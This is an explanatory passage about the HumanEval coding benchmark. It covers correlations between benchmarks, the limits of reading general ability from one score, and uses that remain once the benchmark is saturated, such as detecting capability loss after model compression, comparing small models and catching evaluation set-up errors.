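Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. Correlations were only slightly higher within a subject than between subjects. A narrow set of problems can therefore indicate abilities it doesn't test, as long as they improve along with the abilities it does test. But Epoch AI warns that comparing models from very different years raises these correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost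 any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher.

This reply supports using HumanEval as a rough record of progress over several years, but it doesn't answer Raji and colleagues' objection to inferring general ability from one model's score. The link between short exercises and other programming depends on how developers have built models so far, and it can fail to hold when a developer concentrates on short exercises. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B equalled GPT-3.5 on HumanEval but solved little more than half as many of the real users' problems.

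### Uses for a saturated benchmark

HumanEval can no longer separate the leading models, but people also run benchmarks for other reasons. Bordes and colleagues distinguish evaluations for developing a model, choosing between models, deciding whether one is ready for release, and doing scientific research. HumanEval is still most useful in development, where a quick test that needs little compute can show that something has gone wrong.

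Suppose a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. The original solved 159 of the 164 problems. The compressed version solves 149, failing 11 that the original solved and solving one that the original failed. By the sign test, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would happen only about 0.6% of the time if compression had made no difference. The company would have good reason to investigate before releasing the compressed version.

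HumanEval is better for detecting a decline in a model's capability than for ruling one out. The score can stay the same because the model still reproduces memorized solutions after getting worse at writing new programs, and 164 easy problems might not reveal damage to its work on large projects.

The benchmark also still distinguishes between small models, such as those that run on a laptop or phone, if their scores are well below the ceiling. It gives a rough idea of what developers can now achieve with a model of a given size. Codex needed 12 billion parameters to score 28.8% in 2021, while by 2024 DeepSeek Coder scored 65.2% with 1.3 billion. DeepSeek Coder's much weaker result on NaturalCodeBench suggests that practical programming improved less than these two scores imply, so developers of small models should also test them on newer problems.

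A very low score can also point to a mistake in the set-up. If a large model released in 2026 solves only half of HumanEval, the most likely explanation is an error such as a prompt in the wrong format or a program that cuts off the model's answers. Finding the error this way takes 164 short runs, which is much less work than discovering it halfway through an evaluation on whole software projects.
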